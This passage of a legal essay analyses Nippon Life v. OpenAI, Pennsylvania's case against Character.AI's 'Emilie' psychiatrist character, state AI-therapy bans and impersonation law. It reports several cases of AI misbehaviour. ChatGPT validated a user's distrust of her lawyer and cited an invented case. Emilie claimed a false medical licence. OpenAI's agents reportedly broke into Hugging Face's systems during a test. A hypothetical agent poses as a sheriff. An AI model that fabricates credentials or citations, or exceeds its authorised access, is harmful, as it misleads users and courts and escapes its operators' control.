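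That reasoning would count against ChatGPT. It responds to whatever the user types, including unusual details, so its help is more individual than anything LegalZoom or the bankruptcy site sold. But OpenAI can make an argument that these earlier companies couldn't, because nobody at OpenAI wrote, chose or read the motion that ChatGPT drafted for Graciela Dela Torre. Humans had written Smartlaw's clauses and programmed LegalZoom with Missouri law.

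### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA and had disability cover through a group policy from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 but stopped paying in November 2021 because it had decided she was no longer disabled. She sued in federal court in Chicago. In January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and releasing the insurer from all claims over the policy. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she couldn't bring it again.

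Nippon Life alleges the following. On January 3, 2025, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement. Four days later he replied that she couldn't. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She therefore dismissed her lawyers and continued with ChatGPT. It proposed arguments under the federal rule that lets a judge set aside a judgment, including that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and it drafted the motion. The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

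By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. In the first case, after the motion to reopen, she filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. In the second, Nippon lists 44 motions, memoranda, demands and similar filings, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document is on both of Nippon's lists, so the total is 87, not counting the motion to reopen and the complaints. In one filing, she demanded proof that Nippon's in-house lawyer had really been injured in an accident, after the judge had already granted him extra time.

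Another cited a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that doesn't exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT recognised it and summarised it. (Illinois's supreme court did decide a case of that name in 2011, also about arbitration, which may be where the invention came from.)

Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 on three claims. The first is tortious interference with a contract, which means deliberately and unjustifiably causing someone to break one. The second is aiding Dela Torre's abuse of process, her use of court procedure for an ulterior purpose, which Nippon says was revenge. The third is the unlicensed practice of law. Nippon wants about $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI broke the Attorney Act, and orders forbidding OpenAI to help Dela Torre or to practise law in Illinois. The order against practising law would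 matter most, because it would presumably force OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from answering many legal questions for everyone in the state.

The interference claim looks weakest. Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and deliberately brought about the breach. It says OpenAI knew because Dela Torre told ChatGPT, but a company normally knows things through its staff, and Nippon identifies nobody at OpenAI who read her conversations. It points out that OpenAI monitors chats and employs human reviewers, but that doesn't show that any of them saw hers. The timing also weakens the claim, since by Nippon's own account Dela Torre wanted to reopen the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT. Nippon cites a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft for its owners, but that program, unlike ChatGPT, was useful only to people breaking the game's rules, and its maker knew it.

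The abuse of process claim has a similar gap. It requires OpenAI to have taken part knowingly, and the several pages Nippon spends on Dela Torre's anger don't show that. Nippon's best evidence concerns causation, where it argues that a layperson with injured hands could never have filed so much without ChatGPT. That is plausible, but in some tension with Nippon's decision to end her benefits because it no longer thought her disabled.

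For the licensing claim, Nippon doesn't have to prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement or bore Nippon any ill will. OpenAI has no licence, and drafting court papers for someone else is central to every definition of legal practice. But the Attorney Act protects clients from incompetent representatives, and Nippon was the client's opponent. The client hasn't complained, and she called ChatGPT "a tool specifically designed" for people like her.

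### Why the suit uses the older statute

As Kalish observes, the 1917 Act looks like the natural choice because OpenAI is a corporation. Nippon pleaded the Attorney Act instead and gave no reason. The most likely reason is that the Attorney Act lists actual damages among its remedies, while the 1917 Act is mainly a penal law. The Attorney Act also covers anyone who holds himself out to provide legal services "either directly or indirectly", and "indirectly" suits a company that deals with the public through software.

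The chosen statute begins "no person", which let OpenAI raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a person. Under the 1917 Act, the argument would have been about whether a corporation rendered legal services, and OpenAI is plainly a corporation.

OpenAI moved to dismiss Nippon's lawsuit in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither possesses nor applies legal knowledge or skill (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the brief). It called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to justice, and said that users agree not to rely on it as a substitute for professional advice. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool in doing so, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments had merit. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports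 that OpenAI said Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT. Nippon may already have done that, since its complaint contains a stray reference to "this Counterclaim", which suggests that its lawyers reused text from a claim against Dela Torre.

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a person doesn't help it, because the defendant is OpenAI. The bankruptcy company in *Reynoso* would still have lost if it had argued, correctly, that its website was not a person. The claim about knowledge and skill is no better. A service can require legal skill when a human does it even if the machine that replaces him has none, and the customer receives the same finished motion either way. Nippon Life also notes that ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Examination. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a predictor of likely words.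 That criticism is a bit unfair, since a calculator helps with tax returns without knowing any tax law. The argument that ChatGPT can't have intent is much stronger against the interference and abuse claims, which do require a state of mind.

Nippon replied that OpenAI, as the maker, is responsible for its tool. This is a product liability argument, and Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the whole suit should have been based on product liability. Nippon also argued that OpenAI had shown its own intent by how it trained the model, and cited Gervais and Nay on persistence. OpenAI answered that a court has to find that the AI desired the outcome.

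Then Nippon filed OpenAI's public account of an internal evaluation in which a swarm of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" and said they went "to extreme lengths" to reach their goal. Nippon argues that OpenAI can't describe its models this way in a report and then call them word predictors in a brief.

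The contradiction is embarrassing, but it proves less than Nippon needs. The report concerned autonomous agents trying to pass a test, whereas Dela Torre began asking an ordinary chatbot for help in January 2025. Engineers also say that a program "wants" a password without meaning it literally. The report would carry more weight in a case about an agent that filed motions on its own, because it shows that OpenAI now knows agents can be this persistent. As of October 2026, the judge had not ruled on the motion to dismiss.

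### The friend and the signature

Kalish thinks that if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help, the friend would clearly be liable, because no exemption would apply. New York's bill S7263 also compares a chatbot's answer with a human's. Kalish seems right about the licensing claim, since the friend would have drafted dozens of court papers for somebody else. But a friend who sincerely believed that Dela Torre's lawyers had coerced her would have a decent defence to the other two claims, so the comparison doesn't help Nippon with those.

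Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches a similar conclusion using *Togstad*, a Minnesota case. The court held that a lawyer-client relationship arises when someone seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga thinks a human in ChatGPT's place would probably have failed this test. But *Togstad* concerns when a licensed attorney owes duties to someone who never formally hired him, and ChatGPT has no licence. The case is more useful as a guide to reliance, and a reasonable person might well hesitate to rely on a chatbot whose terms of use warn against it.

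OpenAI prefers to compare ChatGPT to a book. The publisher of a book of legal forms also helps people to sue, and few courts, apart from those in Texas in the early 1990s, would have called that practising law. But a book can't read a letter from your lawyer and take your side against him. ChatGPT gave Dela Torre an opinion on her lawyer's conduct, legal theories about her settlement and a finished motion, each of which is closer to what a friend giving legal help does.

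Dela Torre also signed everything. Federal rules require people without lawyers to sign their own filings, and the signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Courts have begun to enforce this against people who use AI. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court ordered one self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 for citing fictitious cases, and that another in Michigan had to pay $2,900. In January 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois declined to punish a man it suspected of citing material invented by AI, but reminded litigants that "accuracy and honesty matter".

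So Dela Torre answers to the court for *Carr v. Gateway*. OpenAI wants to conclude that she alone answers for it, but her signature doesn't establish that. Signing a paper makes the signer responsible for it without settling whether someone unlicensed prepared it. The man in *Reynoso* also filed his bankruptcy petition in his own name. The signature does weaken Nippon's claim for damages, because a competent adult decided to file every paper. The Mishnah's rule about the adult who accepts the fire would probably excuse OpenAI for the same reason.

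### How common AI-drafted filings are

Dela Torre filed an unusual amount, but her method was not unusual. Kalish reports that two studies found AI-flagged writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers, but the figure appears to describe something else.

This matches a result in Shah and Levy (2026), *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They ran 200 randomly chosen federal civil complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. These are shares of all sampled complaints, including those by lawyers, and Shah and Levy think the sample underrepresents people without lawyers. The 18 percent comes from 36 flagged complaints, so the true share could reasonably be anywhere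 from 13 to 24 percent.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. He scored each complaint for features common in AI prose, such as even sentence length and certain words. Some human writing also scores highly, so he subtracted the rate of high scores from before ChatGPT. That left 13.9 percent of the complaints written without a court form. He notes that the score can't show that any particular person used AI.

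Both studies also found a rise in self-representation. The share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer had been close to 11 percent for years and reached about 17 percent in the latest figures. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI may not be the cause. Household debt was climbing over the same period, federal agencies cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, and self-representation also rose after the 2008 financial crisis. The paper adds that AI detectors are less accurate on kinds of writing they weren't built for and wrongly flag people who write English as a second language. These are fair points about causes and individual documents, but they do less to explain why a detector that found almost no AI writing before 2023 found more in every year after it.

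It is less clear whether AI helps these litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the AI-flagged complaints contained about 50 percent more legal citations than complaints from before ChatGPT. But among complaints that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the unflagged ones, and the flagged ones won no more often. These figures don't establish that AI made the cases worse, because the flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, some of whom may have had hopeless cases that they would never have brought without free help drafting them. Shah and Levy found that outcomes for self-represented litigants as a whole had barely changed.

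The clearer burden falls on courts and opponents. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before ChatGPT, partly because there were more such cases and partly because each one produced more entries. Represented cases became busier too. This is roughly the harm described in Nippon, at national scale. Licensing law wasn't written to prevent it, and even an excellent chatbot that never invented a case would increase the volume of filings just as much.

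### When a lawyer uses the same tools

A lawyer who asks ChatGPT for a motion gets much the same draft as Dela Torre did, but nobody accuses OpenAI of unauthorized practice, because the lawyer adopts the draft and takes responsibility for it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, lawyers must understand the benefits and risks of the AI they use, protect their clients' confidences and, as Pierga summarises it, carefully review the output before relying on it. The usual rules on supervision and fees also apply under the opinion, so a lawyer who bills by the hour can't charge for the hours the software saved.

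How much review is enough depends on the task. A summary of a document that the lawyer has already read needs a quick look, but to check a case citation, someone has to find the case and read it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for help, but lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate.

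The biggest difference between a lawyer's client and a chatbot's user is confidentiality. A lawyer generally needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's secrets into a tool that may learn from them. Dela Torre uploaded her own lawyer's letter and may have lost the legal privilege that protected it. A lawyer would have had a duty to warn her.

Lawyers also may not help others to practise without a licence. Suppose a company sells AI-drafted divorce papers and pays a retired lawyer $2 a time to sign them. If he reads each set, asks the client about anything odd and corrects the mistakes, he is practising law with the AI as his assistant. If he signs 400 a day without opening them, the company is doing the legal work and he is renting out his licence. He could lose that licence, and the company could face the same charge that Nippon has brought against OpenAI.

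## What counts as practising medicine or therapy

A doctor could rent out her licence just as the retired lawyer does, by signing AI-written treatment plans without reading them. The harder cases involve no doctor. For those, American states rely on medical practice acts, which define medicine and reserve it to licensed people. Their definitions are more settled than those of legal practice, and they often cover offers and claims as well as treatment.

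### How the statutes define practice

New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. Read literally, that covers a mother who diagnoses her son's chickenpox. California avoids this result by exempting family remedies given at home. Texas counts diagnosis and treatment as practice only if the person publicly claims to be a physician or charges for the service, directly or indirectly.

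Suppose a woman in Texas describes a rash to a free chatbot, which suggests eczema and reminds her that it isn't a doctor. The chatbot's company probably hasn't practised medicine there. If she gets the same answer on a $20 monthly plan, the state could argue that the company is indirectly charging for a diagnosis. In New York, it doesn't matter whether the company charges.

As with practising law, anyone may give out general information. The publisher of a web page listing the symptoms of depression isn't practising medicine. Telling a particular man that he has depression and should start on 50 mg of sertraline is diagnosing and prescribing. A chatbot can move from general information to diagnosing and prescribing in a few messages, often because the user asked it to.

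Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act defines medicine by its aims of curing disease and preserving health, and it excludes healing by prayer. The Act also prohibits unlicensed people from claiming authority to practise, so an unlicensed person who advertises as a physician breaks it even without seeing a patient.

It makes sense that the state's medical board can get an injunction without showing that a patient was injured, because the harm from a fake doctor may appear years later or never be traced to him. If the board finds an unlicensed man stitching wounds in his garage, it should be able to stop him before a patient gets an infection. Pennsylvania's supreme court reasoned similarly in a 1947 case about taxis running without the required certificate. It said that continuing conduct the legislature has made unlawful is itself an irreparable injury to the public.

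Cooley (2026) discusses Pennsylvania's suit alongside federal law, which applies separately. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device, but its clearance only makes the software legal to sell and doesn't license anyone to practise medicine.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board asked a state court to stop Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, from practising medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State alleges that one of its investigators, working in Harrisburg, opened a free account with his government email address and created a character to talk through. It alleges that he then searched for "psychiatry", found a large number of characters and chose one named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

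He told Emilie he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether Emilie could itself assess whether medication might help, and it replied: "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence.

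Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) describes the chatbot Emilie as claiming authority to prescribe. The state alleges slightly less, that Emilie claimed only to be able to carry out an assessment that bore on medication. Emilie named no drug and gave no firm diagnosis. The state's single count therefore relies on what Emilie claimed to be, and treats the title of psychiatrist and the false licence number each as unauthorized practice on its own. This makes the case easier to win, but winning would do little to settle when a chatbot's health advice becomes medical practice.

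By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times, which shows that the character was public and popular but not how many people used it. The state doesn't allege that Emilie gave a licence number to anyone but the investigator, and he wasn't deceived, since he knew he was testing a chatbot. These two points would badly weaken a private fraud claim, but they don't help the company much against a regulator that doesn't need a victim and, as Troutman Pepper Locke notes, isn't asking for damages.

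### Who practised, if a user wrote the character

The state's main allegation is that Character Technologies practised medicine "by allowing" the character to pose as a licensed doctor. Alston & Bird (2026) similarly describe the theory as the company "permitting" the persona to talk to users. This is an odd use of "practise", because allowing an act is usually different from performing it. A landlord who knowingly rents a room to a fake surgeon may be guilty of helping him, but we would not normally say that the landlord had practised surgery.

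Later in its petition the state puts its claim better, alleging that the company practised "through the use of its artificial intelligence system". On this version the company is not much like a landlord, because its own model produced every reply the investigator received.

However, a user created Emilie, according to both Dechert and Brown, in *No AI Law, No Problem*. The user, perhaps a student, seems to have supplied a name, a title and a situation, and the model added the London medical school and the licence number. The user earned nothing, wasn't present for the conversation and wrote what looks like the opening of a story, so calling them an unlicensed psychiatrist would be harsh.

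The answer would change if the author had wanted to deceive people. Suppose a man who sells supplements writes a character called Dr. Cole, gives it a false licence number to recite and instructs it to recommend his pills. He is the obvious offender, because he is using the software much as the mother used the nurse's child. The company would look more like the landlord, at least until somebody complained.

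Character Technologies has a reason to stress the user's part, because Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A commentator quoted by TechTarget expected the company to rely on the statute. But that protection might not cover the licence number if the model invented it, since no user would have posted it.

The company's knowledge matters less, because none of the provisions the state quotes requires the offender to know that a false claim is being made, and an injunction governs future conduct. Character Technologies has known about its psychiatrist characters since May, even if it did not know in April.

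### The fiction defence

The company has responded that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-playing, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. This defence is stronger than it may sound. Many actors claim to be doctors on television, and no medical board has gone after them. The investigator had also created a character to speak through, and in a role-play between a psychiatrist and her patient, it is natural to ask about the psychiatrist's licence, and an honest answer would spoil the scene.

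But a viewer can't describe her own symptoms to a television doctor and get a reply. If she met the actor and asked whether he was a doctor, he would say no. Emilie had no such way to step out of character. A user who had begun to wonder whether the conversation was serious would probably have asked the same question as the investigator and received a false answer.

The disclaimers are the company's best evidence, because they give users the truth when the character does not. How much they help depends on the reader. Most of Emilie's users presumably knew they were playing. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she wasn't convinced users take in such warnings, given how many people turn to chatbots with real symptoms. She may be right, but she didn't cite a study of Character.AI's users.

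Kindroid, a rival site, gave White a more technical version of the defence: a model playing a physician makes up a licence number just as it would make up a patient's history, without consulting any register. That is accurate, but it implies that any doctor character is liable to do this when asked, so a company can hardly claim to be surprised by the next false number. Such claims also seem avoidable, since the general-purpose chatbots that a reporter tried did not make them.

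I think the defence is reasonable for the title "doctor of psychiatry", which is part of the character. It is poor for a Pennsylvania licence number, because that is a claim about a real register and a patient might rely on it. A company could keep its fictional doctors and still have them break character when someone asks about credentials, which would do very little harm to the fiction.

### The defendant's bankruptcy

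The court doesn't appear to have ruled on any of this. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but there is an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania could probably have continued its case.

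The sale of the platform is a bigger problem. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the website, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and the bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Adult users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, so Emilie may get a new owner. The state has sued only Character Technologies, which would soon have no chatbots for a court to restrain.

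Pennsylvania would then have to bring the buyer into the case or start again. Buyers in bankruptcy usually take assets free of the seller's debts, but that doesn't entitle them to break licensing law. If Emilie gives out a licence number next year, the new owner will be allowing it.

### State bans on AI therapy

Legislatures worried about chatbots posing as therapists have passed bans without waiting for the courts. Nevada and Illinois did so in 2025, and the other five states on Ruder's list had followed by November 2026. The laws differ in what they ban.

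Since August 2025, no person or organisation in Illinois may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Offenders can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, but it exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. The first two exemptions describe services provided by humans, namely religious leaders and people who have experienced mental illness or addiction themselves. A chatbot priest that comforted a depressed user would therefore probably not qualify, though a human priest would.

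Nevada prohibits companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a human did it, and from representing that their system can provide such care. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation. A general chatbot that people use as a therapist is probably outside the first prohibition because of the words "specifically programmed".

Tennessee's SB 1580 prohibits only the claim that an AI system can act as a qualified mental health professional, so a company could let a chatbot conduct something very like therapy as long as it did not make that claim. A breach counts as a deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection law, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and customers can also sue.

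Suppose a start-up sells a chatbot called Calm Friend that takes users through exercises for panic attacks, and never calls it a therapist. The start-up is probably safe in Tennessee. In Nevada the answer depends on whether a psychologist who ran the same exercises would be providing mental health care, and she probably would be. In Illinois the start-up would have to argue that the chatbot is self-help material, like a workbook, even though it replies to its users and a workbook does not.

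No state appears to have announced a fine under these laws, but some companies have changed their products. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app sold as AI therapy, had blocked new users in Illinois and was urging them to write to their legislators. Its makers complained that the law had banned apps like theirs and left general chatbots free to cause harm. They have an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some force, since a teenager who can't get Ash can still open ChatGPT. Earkick, another app, dropped the therapy language it had adopted after users began calling its chatbot a therapist in their reviews.

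The bans also forbid some things that may work. A clinic in Illinois couldn't offer its patients Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth, even with a psychologist watching every message. In 2025 the researchers published a randomised trial of Therabot in which staff monitored the conversations and could step in. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by about half on average, much more than among people on a waiting list. The comparison group got no treatment, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

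Illinois regulates licensed therapists separately from the companies that make the software. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing, and for notes if the client consents in writing to having sessions recorded. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada similarly limits therapists mostly to administrative uses of AI. A therapist who breaks these rules is the offender, even though she is licensed and the software company may have done nothing wrong.

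Illinois requires a human to conduct the therapy conversation as well as approve the result. This is stricter than the approach in medicine, where a doctor usually only has to review and adopt the software's draft. It is closer to the Catholic view of confession than to the ordinary view of a prescription.

### Doctors who rely on AI

A physician who uses AI must still treat patients as a reasonably competent physician in her field would. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised that a physician who uses AI is responsible for how she responds to its recommendations. She should be able to give a reason for following them and should record her reasons if she departs from them. The federation added that following AI without a reason might fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

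The argument for letting doctors use tools that patients can't safely rely on alone is that doctors can catch the errors. Kraschnewski co-authored a study published in May 2026 in which physicians judged the diagnoses of common language models accurate about 76 percent of the time. She argued that doctors can check the output against their medical training before it affects anyone. This protects patients only if the doctor notices the errors, and a doctor who has to approve 300 suggestions an hour will probably accept them all, including the roughly one in four that are wrong.

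Malpractice law may give doctors an incentive to agree with AI advice. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had received advice from an AI system and whose patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor who followed it less harshly than the one who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Participants read short written scenarios, without the expert testimony and arguments of a trial, but a cautious doctor might well conclude that agreeing is safer.

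Doctors could eventually be negligent for not using AI, too. In 1974 Washington's supreme court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test people under forty. The test was cheap and harmless, and it would have saved much of her sight. A patient whose doctor never ran her scan through a cheap and reliable program could make the same argument.

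Hospitals are usually liable through their employees' negligence, which generally requires that an employee was negligent. Law360's *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce wants Pennsylvania's supreme court to overturn a record malpractice award on the ground that no individual hospital employee was found negligent. The Chamber calls the result "team liability". If it prevails, a hospital whose software misreads a scan could argue that it is not liable because each human involved was careful.

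That argument has a limit. Pennsylvania has recognised since 1991 that hospitals also owe patients duties of their own, including a duty to use reasonable care in maintaining safe and adequate equipment. A hospital that installed a program without checking it on its own patients could breach that duty even if every doctor on the ward did nothing wrong.

The 12-member Pennsylvania task force that investigated Character.AI is also checking whether licensed professionals are misusing AI companions, according to the Shapiro Administration. Utah, by contrast, is running a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions.

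### Negligence without a doctor

Malpractice law depends on there being a doctor, so much of it does not apply to a suit that parents brought against OpenAI over a schedule ChatGPT allegedly designed for tapering their daughter's epilepsy drug. Doctors normally reduce such drugs gradually and under supervision, because stopping too fast can cause prolonged seizures.

If a neurologist had written the schedule, the parents would have an ordinary malpractice case. He would have owed their daughter a duty because she was his patient. Another neurologist would testify about how a competent one reduces that drug in a patient like her, and the jury would compare the schedule with that testimony.

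ChatGPT had no patients, and no profession sets its standard of care. A court could hold OpenAI to a neurologist's standard, as courts have often done with unlicensed people who passed themselves off as doctors. But that reasoning depends on the pretence, which is the complaint against Emilie and not obviously the one here. A court could instead hold OpenAI to the standard of a reasonably careful AI company. It would then judge OpenAI on how it tested and restricted a system that answers an enormous number of health questions, rather than on one schedule, as it would judge the neurologist, and one terrible answer doesn't prove that the testing was careless.

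The parents' allegation of unlicensed practice may help them less than they hope. In 1926 New York's highest court heard the case of a patient left paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor with no medical licence. It held that the missing licence was not itself evidence of negligence, because only bad treatment could have hurt her. New York's legislature later reversed that rule. California, where the parents are suing, presumes negligence when someone's violation of a statute causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. The parents would still have to show that the schedule was dangerous, since a licence wouldn't have made it any safer.

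Although OpenAI benefits in some ways from not being a doctor, it loses the protection of California's cap on damages for pain or grief in malpractice suits, which covers only licensed health care providers. OpenAI can't claim that cap while saying that it doesn't practise medicine.

OpenAI could instead compare itself to a publisher, as it does in the Nippon case. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the book to decide what to pick. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts. But the book gave every reader the same information, whereas ChatGPT allegedly wrote a schedule for one woman.

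A 2025 ruling against Character Technologies offers the parents another argument. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports that a Florida judge let a mother's suit over her son's death go forward, treating the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. A tapering schedule looks like an expression, so the parents' lawyers would do better to concentrate on the lack of anything to stop the system from changing the dose of an anti-seizure drug, which looks more like a defect. The Florida case settled, and by Moen's count no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026.

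An adult who follows a chatbot's advice against her doctor's may be partly at fault, and California reduces her damages by her share of the fault. The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for his delay in getting treatment must also persuade a jury that he would have seen a doctor in time without the chatbot.

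## Claiming a licence or an identity

Pennsylvania's case over the chatbot psychiatrist "Emilie" depends on what the chatbot claimed to be, since it prescribed nothing. A false claim like that can break three kinds of rules that people tend to lump together as impersonation. Title laws bar unqualified people from using words such as "physician". Impersonation laws forbid pretending to be a particular person or an official. Consumer protection law forbids misleading customers about what they are getting.

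Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot falsely tells a patient, "I'm Dr. Patel from the Elm Street clinic, and a human reads every message." The chatbot has used a protected title, impersonated a real doctor and misdescribed the service. If it had said only "I'm a doctor", no particular doctor could complain of being impersonated. The claim that a human reads every message uses no title, but the patient may rely on it most.

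These laws also differ on intent, and that difference decides most cases in which a model makes up a credential that nobody at the company wrote.

### Protected titles

In New York, a person without authority commits a misdemeanour by using a professional title and a felony by holding themselves out as able to practise a licensed profession. In California, anyone without a medical licence commits a misdemeanour by putting "doctor" or "physician" on a sign, business card or advertisement in a way that implies they are one. None of these provisions mentions an intent to deceive.

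That doesn't quite make liability strict. New York courts have to assume that a crime requires a guilty state of mind unless the legislature has clearly said otherwise, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that somebody at the company knew the chatbot was calling itself a doctor.

Under English law, a person commits an offence by "wilfully and falsely" pretending to be a physician, and the offence of posing as a barrister also requires wilfulness. In 1951 an English court upheld the acquittal of a man who had advertised himself as a "naturopath physician", because he honestly believed that his diploma entitled him to. If a London company's model calls itself a physician and the staff did not expect it to, nobody has wilfully pretended to be one.

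In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) points out that a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone sick with medical advice is criminally liable. She says the same standard should apply to chatbots that hallucinate licences. But a human impostor knows he has no licence, while often nobody at a chatbot company knows that the model is claiming one. Her bill, S7263, avoids this difficulty by letting injured users sue for damages, where knowledge and intent matter much less than in a criminal case.

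### Real people and officials

Laws against impersonating a particular person usually do require a bad purpose. In New York, the crime consists of pretending to be somebody else and doing something in that character, intending to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud. The state's highest court applied this law in 2014 to Raphael Golb, whose father was a scholar of the Dead Sea Scrolls. Golb had sent emails in the name of one of his father's rivals, in which the rival seemed to admit plagiarism. The court upheld his convictions for those emails but threw out others based only on his opening email accounts in other people's names.

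Impersonation laws mostly don't cover invented characters. California's offence of online impersonation applies only to impersonating "another actual person", which excludes Emilie, who is fictional. The pharmacy chatbot is different because Dr. Patel is a real person, but a prosecutor would still need to prove that a human meant to harm or defraud someone.

Officials get more protection. Under federal law, a person who pretends to be a US officer and acts as one, or uses the pretence to get money, can go to prison for up to three years. The statute required an intent to defraud until Congress dropped those words in 1948, and courts have disagreed since about whether the requirement still applies.

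Suppose a debt collector in New York tells an AI agent to phone people who owe money, be firm and recover as much as possible. On one call the agent says it is a deputy sheriff, and the frightened borrower pays $600. New York punishes anyone who pretends to be a public servant in order to make another person submit to that authority. Nobody at the company had that aim, so nobody there committed the offence. That would change if a manager had heard the recordings and kept the agent running because the sheriff claim brought in money.

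### The FTC's impersonation rule

The borrower would do better under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, acts against practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead.

Since April 2024, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) has made it a violation to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body, a business or an officer of either, or to falsely claim their endorsement. "Officer" includes employees and agents, and "business" includes nonprofits, so the rule covers a chatbot that claims to be a particular doctor if a clinic employs that doctor.

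A false statement is material if it is likely to affect somebody's choice or conduct regarding goods or services. Whether the speaker is human can easily be material. In a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, chatbots or human staff phoned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese lender to sell them loans. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots did as well as skilled staff, but disclosing it at the start of the call cut sales by about 80 percent.

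During the rulemaking, some commenters asked the FTC to require a guilty state of mind, but it refused. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to get a refund for the borrower who paid the fake deputy. To collect civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, it must show that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that this knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A file of complaints about a deputy sheriff who calls about credit card debt would be such a circumstance.

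The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, objected that the FTC's draft impersonation rule would make it illegal to go to a Halloween party dressed as an FTC commissioner. The FTC responded by adding the word "materially" and limiting the rule to commerce, so the final version doesn't cover recreational costumes, art, or political and other non-commercial speech. It also doesn't cover an author who publishes a free story containing a fake sheriff. A companion app that sells subscriptions is in commerce, so its owner would have to argue that reasonable users don't take its characters literally.

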